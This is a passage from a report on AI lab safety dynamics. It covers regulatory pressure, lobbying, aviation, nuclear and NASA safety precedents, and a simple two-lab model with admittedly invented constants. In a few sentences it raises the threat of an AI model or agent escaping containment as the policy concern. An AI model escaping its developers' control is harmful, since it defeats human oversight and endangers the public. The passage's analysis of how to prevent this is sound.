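SB 243 had three advantages over a bill on loss of control. Legislators could meet a victim's family, the remedy was narrow, and companies could comply without slowing model development. If an AI model escapes but harms nobody, the incident may reveal a greater danger, but it will seldom produce as much political pressure as a case with a victim.

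### How the pressure can dissipate

Policy resistance can weaken the outside-pressure loop even when people are concerned. WillPetillo and colleagues argue that voluntary promises make binding rules seem unnecessary, set a low standard, and leave companies to report on themselves. The September accord fits this description. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

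However, the Senate was deadlocked before anyone signed the accord, so the accord did not cause the deadlock. Everett and Gold reported the deadlock early on the morning of the signing, and two weeks earlier Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. The accord also did not prevent stronger bills two months later. Opponents may yet use the accord to argue against those bills, or Congress may make the accord's practices compulsory.

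The evidence that companies try to influence AI rules is much better than the evidence of how much they succeed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The governor said the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, so it is unclear whether lobbying was decisive. In 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on AI in the 2028 election to far exceed that in the 2026 midterms. If both sides spend more, the lobbying loop will not necessarily become stronger.

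WillPetillo and colleagues also warn that companies may narrow the meaning of "safety" to less serious problems to satisfy the public without dealing with the main danger. There is little evidence that labs have done this deliberately to avoid regulation, but existing laws do contain narrow definitions, such as those for the incident reports that California requires. Politicians can also redirect concern. At the White House meeting in September, Trump said the companies would respond to opposition to data centres by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. This may satisfy residents worried about their bills, but it would not help contain an AI agent.

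Compliance can also take time from prevention. In the one-lab model from earlier, a lab with safeguards at 0.6 and the usual release pace has 14% of its staff time left for prevention and needs 12% to keep its safeguards from declining. If paperwork took 3% of staff time from the time set aside for safety, only 11% would be left for prevention and the safeguards would start to weaken. The tipping point would rise from 0.5 to 0.65. A lab could avoid this by hiring more people, and some compliance work is prevention, such as a test the lab would otherwise have skipped. No public data show how much time AI labs spend on compliance or what that work replaces.

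### Why regulation might work anyway

Cook and Rasmussen give aviation and nuclear power as examples of industries that keep their safety line fairly steady. Both have regulators that can stop a company from operating. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Victims' families campaigned for stricter rules, and Congress passed a law in August 2010. The FAA then introduced new limits on pilots' working hours and, in 2013, raised the flight time required of most new airline co-pilots from 250 hours to 1,500. After the Colgan crash, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person until January 2025.

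That record doesn't prove each rule worked. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the experience rule would not have stopped either from flying. Better aircraft and the industry's own reporting systems also contributed to the record. But airlines competed hard on price throughout this period, and safety did not collapse. Common rules help because an airline that spends money on training knows its competitors have to do the same.

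After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear regulator tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, thanks to both the regulator and the industry's own inspectors. American utilities also ordered no new reactors for nearly 30 years, partly because of the stricter rules but also because of high interest rates and weak demand for electricity. Critics of AI regulation fear a similar loss of useful technology, while people who want AI development to slow down might welcome some of that loss.

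Regulators of aviation and nuclear power also had time to write rules, because aircraft and reactors stay in service for decades. A rule that arrives four years after an accident still applies to most of the machines it was written for. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, it would release seven more flagship models during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait.

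## The loops combined: a worked model of two labs

Rivals, incidents, staff shortages and regulators affect a lab at the same time, so a measure that works on one loop alone may fail once the others react. Safety researchers often simulate several loops together. Shire, Jun and Robinson, in *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, found 63 articles from 1984 to 2016 that applied system dynamics to safety, most often in health care and construction. The most useful precedent for AI labs is a series of models of NASA, whose engineers also build new and poorly understood machines to a deadline.

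### NASA after *Columbia*

After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) combined nine smaller models of the shuttle programme in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*. These cover the launch rate, safety funding, the safety organisation's status, its staff's skills, the quality of its work, learning from incidents, the ageing of the shuttles, technical risk, and senior managers' view of how well the programme is doing.

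When launches succeed, managers expect more launches and come to see the shuttle as safe, so they spend less on safety. The higher launch rate wears out the shuttles and leaves engineers less time for each investigation, so they more often fix symptoms rather than causes. An accident reverses managers' priorities, but only until about the time flights resume, so risk dips slightly and then climbs again.

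Leveson and colleagues then tested several changes:

| Change | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Fix only symptoms after an accident | Risk rises quickly |
| Fix only underlying causes | Risk is much lower |
| Divide the same resources between symptoms and causes | Risk is higher than if engineers fix only causes, because they finish neither job |
| Give safety decisions to an independent technical authority | Risk is lower but still rises over time |
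| Hire contractors for more of the work | Risk barely changes until NASA can no longer oversee them, then rises steeply |

The independent authority reduced risk in the simulation because the modellers assumed that it would employ respected engineers with real power, that staff could report problems without fear, and that reviewers would prefer to fix causes. Even with these assumptions, simulated risk could keep rising because the shuttles age and people become complacent. The simulation provides no evidence that NASA could create such an authority.

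Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, looked at how the authority might fail. They ran an extended model 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30%. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it gained influence quickly, then lost it and never recovered.

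Investigations could contribute to this collapse. At first, staff worked faster as more problems came in, which is a balancing loop. As the workload grew, they cut corners and their fixes became less effective. A backlog built up and the loop became reinforcing.

These simulations also suggest which warning signs are useful. NASA could issue a waiver to fly a shuttle that didn't meet every safety requirement. In the simulations, waivers piled up only when risk was already rising fast, while the number of open investigations gave an earlier warning. Dulac and colleagues also recommended tracking whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers. An AI lab could track its own open safety investigations and its recruitment of safety staff.

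A later paper, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA’s Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), modelled Constellation, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. The model drew on interviews with 44 NASA employees and on the agency's budget and workforce data. In the simulation, enforcing the schedule aggressively saved less than 2% of development time and made the finished system much less safe. Exhausted engineers made more mistakes, and correcting the mistakes used up most of the time saved. Giving safety work a high priority reduced costs, because engineers had less to redo.

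Rushing may save an AI lab more time than this, because the lab can release a flawed model and patch it later. The Constellation result was also never tested in practice, because the US government cancelled the programme in 2010.

### Adding a rival to the one-lab model

The NASA models have dozens of variables but no competitor. The one-lab model from earlier is much simpler, and adding a competitor to it takes only one more assumption. As long as urgent work leaves some time for prevention, safety capability S changes each quarter by

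a(B − hP(1 − S)) − dS

The constants keep their invented values for the safety budget (B = 0.3), the urgent workload without safeguards (h = 0.4), the productivity of prevention (a = 0.5) and the share of capability that goes stale (d = 0.1). Setting the change to zero and solving for the release pace P gives the fastest pace a lab can keep up without losing capability:

fastest sustainable pace = (B − dS ÷ a) ÷ (h(1 − S))

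| Safety capability S | Fastest sustainable pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.125 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 |

Suppose two labs both release at the usual pace of 1. One has a safety capability of 0.6 and its rival has 0.7. The rival speeds up to 1.25, which is within its limit, so its safeguards keep improving. The first lab has to decide how much of the gap in pace to close. Race models are meant to explain that choice, but here it is an assumption.

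If the lab closes half the gap, its pace is 1.125 and its capability stays at 0.6. If it matches the rival's pace, its capability falls by 0.01 in the first quarter and by more in each later quarter. After about ten quarters, its capability is down to 0.4, at which point urgent work takes up the whole safety budget and prevention stops. Over the same period, the rival's capability rises from 0.7 to 0.8, although both labs release equally often. Managers at the first lab could therefore cite the rival's good record as evidence that the pace is safe, although it is safe only for the rival.

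The rival may also react to being followed. Suppose it adds half of any increase in the first lab's pace to its own 1.25, while the first lab continues to close half the gap. The rival then settles at about 1.33 and the first lab at about 1.17. The first lab is now above its limit and starts to decline, while the rival has no room left to improve. If each lab instead matches the other's increases in full, the pace rises by another 0.25 each round until something outside the model stops them, such as a shortage of computing power.

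### Three policies for the lab that keeps up

Suppose the first lab keeps to a pace of 1.25 and the rival does too. The tipping point with a 30% safety budget is then 0.667, so a lab that rises above that point can return to that budget and still recover. The table compares three policies for a lab that acts immediately, at 0.6, and one that waits until it reaches 0.4.

| Policy | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 |
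|---|---|---|
| No change | Falls to 0.4 in about ten quarters | Keeps falling |
| Raise the safety budget to 40% of staff time | Passes 0.667 in two quarters | Passes 0.667 in twelve quarters |
| Reserve 15% of staff time for prevention | Settles at 0.75, with some urgent work undone for 11 quarters | Settles at 0.75, with some urgent work undone for 19 quarters |
| Add to the budget immediately as urgent work grows | Passes 0.667 in four quarters | Keeps falling |

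Waiting until capability has fallen to 0.4 before increasing the budget makes the increase six times as expensive, because the lab needs the extra staff for twelve quarters instead of two. If managers wait another two quarters, capability falls to about 0.32 and a 40% budget is no longer enough to stop the decline.

If the extra safety staff come from the teams that build and release models, the share of staff on that work falls from 70% to 60%. If the lab slows in proportion, its pace drops from 1.25 to about 1.07. This would help its safeguards recover, but the rival would pull ahead, giving managers a reason to reverse the policy. Managers could also treat the larger safety team as permission to release more often. At a pace of 1.875, a lab at 0.6 would again lose 0.01 a quarter, as it did before the budget rose, so policy resistance would have cancelled the entire benefit.

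**Reserved time.** The lab keeps its 30% budget but gives half of it to prevention, whatever else happens. Prevention then adds 0.075 to capability each quarter, while a tenth of existing capability becomes outdated, so capability settles at 0.75 from any starting level. Release pace does not affect this result, because a rival can't reduce the lab's prevention time by speeding up.

The disadvantage is that staff have to leave known problems unsolved. At 0.6, urgent work needs 20% of staff time and gets 15%, so 25% of it goes undone. At the usual release pace, the shortfall would be small and last only two quarters. Managers would need to keep people on prevention while users complained about problems those people could have fixed. Managers at the BP refinery faced a similar temporary increase in costs, which they had learned from a game to expect. The calculation also assumes that nobody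 later moves spare time from urgent work to prevention. If they did, capability would rise above 0.75.

Managers automatically add one hour to the safety budget for every four hours of urgent work, which adds 0.1P(1 − S) to B in the model. This incident-response loop lowers the tipping point from 0.667 to about 0.43 if the extra time is available at once.

A delay weakens this policy considerably. Suppose that the extra staff arrive a fixed number of quarters after the urgent work that prompted managers to add them:

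| Delay | Capability the lab needs at the start to recover |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Two quarters | 0.49 |
| Four quarters | 0.54 |
| Eight quarters | Just over 0.60 |

The lab loses capability while it waits for extra staff, and too few arrive because managers based the number on an earlier, smaller workload. A lab at 0.6 recovers easily if the delay is one year but narrowly fails if it is two. The policy's success may therefore depend on whether the lab moves existing staff or hires new ones. OpenAI announced new safeguards four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so a lab can probably reassign people and computing power within a quarter. Recruiting and training specialists takes longer.

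### What the model leaves out

The model ignores the harm that unhandled incidents cause. Under the reserved-time policy, it drops any incident work left undone at the end of each quarter. If that work carried over, the backlog would grow for 11 quarters and clear in about the 29th. Some of the unhandled incidents would also create new ones, as in the NASA simulation. A lab that reserved time for prevention would therefore need an exception for incidents that could cause serious harm, and managers under pressure might apply that exception to every incident.

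The model also leaves out rare disasters. Safety capability measures only how much urgent work a lab avoids, which mostly reflects common problems such as jailbreaks. A lab could score 0.9 and still have no way to contain an escaping agent. Managers who used the score to judge the risk of catastrophe would make the same mistake as the regulator in the confidence-trap simulation.

Revenue could change the results in either direction. The safety budget is a share of staff time, so a lab that loses customers because it releases slowly may end up with 30% of a smaller workforce's time for safety. Customers might also leave a lab whose safeguards are failing, which would give the lab a reason to slow down that the model omits.

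A regulator could limit both labs' pace. At a common limit of 1.125, a lab at 0.6 would hold steady, but one at 0.5 would still decline because it can sustain only the usual pace. A limit strict enough for the weakest lab would also slow labs that could safely go faster. The regulator could instead tie each lab's limit to evidence about its safeguards, but labs would then have a reason to make that evidence look good.

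### Whether invented numbers help

This arithmetic could make guesses look like measurements. If the lab's safety budget were 33% of staff time instead of 30%, the tipping point at the faster pace would be 0.57, and the lab at 0.6 would recover without any new policy. Outsiders don't know any lab's safety budget nearly that precisely, so they can't use the model to tell whether a real lab is declining.

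People can also find numbers more persuasive than they should. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues report in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the Constellation result about schedule pressure surprised managers, who found the mathematical analysis "very compelling". Yet the 2007 report advised readers not to focus too closely on specific values.

Managers who plan without a model also make assumptions about how long incidents take to handle and how quickly safeguards become outdated, but they don't write them down. To write an equation, they have to state each assumption, which lets colleagues dispute each one separately.

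Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, describes how to validate a model systematically. He defines a valid model as one that people can justifiably trust for a particular purpose, so the same model could be good enough for teaching but not for setting a budget. Modellers should first compare each equation and constant with what they know about the real system, then try extreme values and see whether the results still make sense. They should check whether the model reproduces past behaviour only after those tests, and they should look for patterns such as trends and cycles instead of exact values.

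The two-lab model fails when tested at extreme values. If a lab stops releasing models, its safety capability rises to 1.5, although 1 is supposed to mean that releases cause no urgent work. The model needs a cap on capability or, better, an equation in which prevention becomes harder as capability rises. At the other extreme, a lab with no safeguards and a pace of 1.25 has urgent work worth 50% of staff time but a budget of only 30%. The model ignores the work that exceeds the budget, so it leaves out the harm from unhandled incidents.

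Matching past data would not show that the model is correct. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, count disagreement over the role of historical data among the pertinent criticisms of the method. Barlas argues in *Tests of Model Behavior that can Detect Structural Flaws* that comparing a model's output with observed behaviour is generally a weak test, because a model can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons. For example, pressure from a rival or the departure of experienced staff could produce the same two-year decline in a lab's safeguards, but the lab would need a different remedy for each.

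The critic is right about the exact thresholds. Some comparisons between policies are more robust, because they follow from the form of the equations. Reserved time protects prevention from a rival's pace whatever the constants are, as long as the lab keeps the reserve. But how quickly the larger budget works depends on its size. Raising the budget to 32% instead of 40% would only keep a lab at 0.6 where it is.

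### Data that would replace the guesses

A lab could estimate most of the constants from its own records. To show how much an error in each constant matters, the table also gives the tipping point at a pace of 1.25 when that constant is 10% lower or higher. With the original values, the tipping point is 0.67.

| Constant | Tipping point if 10% lower | Tipping point if 10% higher | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
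| B, safety budget | 0.77 | 0.57 | Time records for all staff who do safety work, including those outside the safety team |
| h, urgent workload without safeguards | 0.60 | 0.71 | Hours spent on patches, investigations and late fixes for each release, with a separate measure of S |
| a, productivity of prevention | 0.72 | 0.63 | Improvement in safeguards per hour of prevention work |
| d, share of capability that goes stale | 0.63 | 0.71 | How many of last quarter's safeguards still work against new models and new attacks |

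A lab can't separate h from S using time records alone. If it spends 16% of staff time on urgent work at the usual pace, it could have S = 0.6 and h = 0.4, or S = 0.5 and h = 0.32. If it raised its pace to 1.25, it would decline in the first case and hold steady in the second. The lab therefore needs a direct measure of its safeguards, such as the share of a standard set of attacks they stop. It would have to keep adding new attacks to the set, or engineers would learn to block those in it without making the model much safer.

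Estimating *a* takes the most care because labs often assign prevention work to the teams with the worst problems, and those teams may improve simply because a bad quarter is usually followed by a more normal one. To avoid this bias, a lab could randomly choose which of several similar product teams get protected prevention time first, then compare their safeguards and urgent workloads with those of the teams still waiting.

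Studying the rivalry between labs requires different evidence. Release dates show how fast each lab moves but not why. Two labs might speed up at the same time because both received new chips. Internal planning documents would show whether managers brought a launch forward after hearing about a competitor, and by how many weeks. Incident records could show how soon after an incident extra people started work. Outsiders rarely see such documents, though California's lawsuit against OpenAI may bring some into court.
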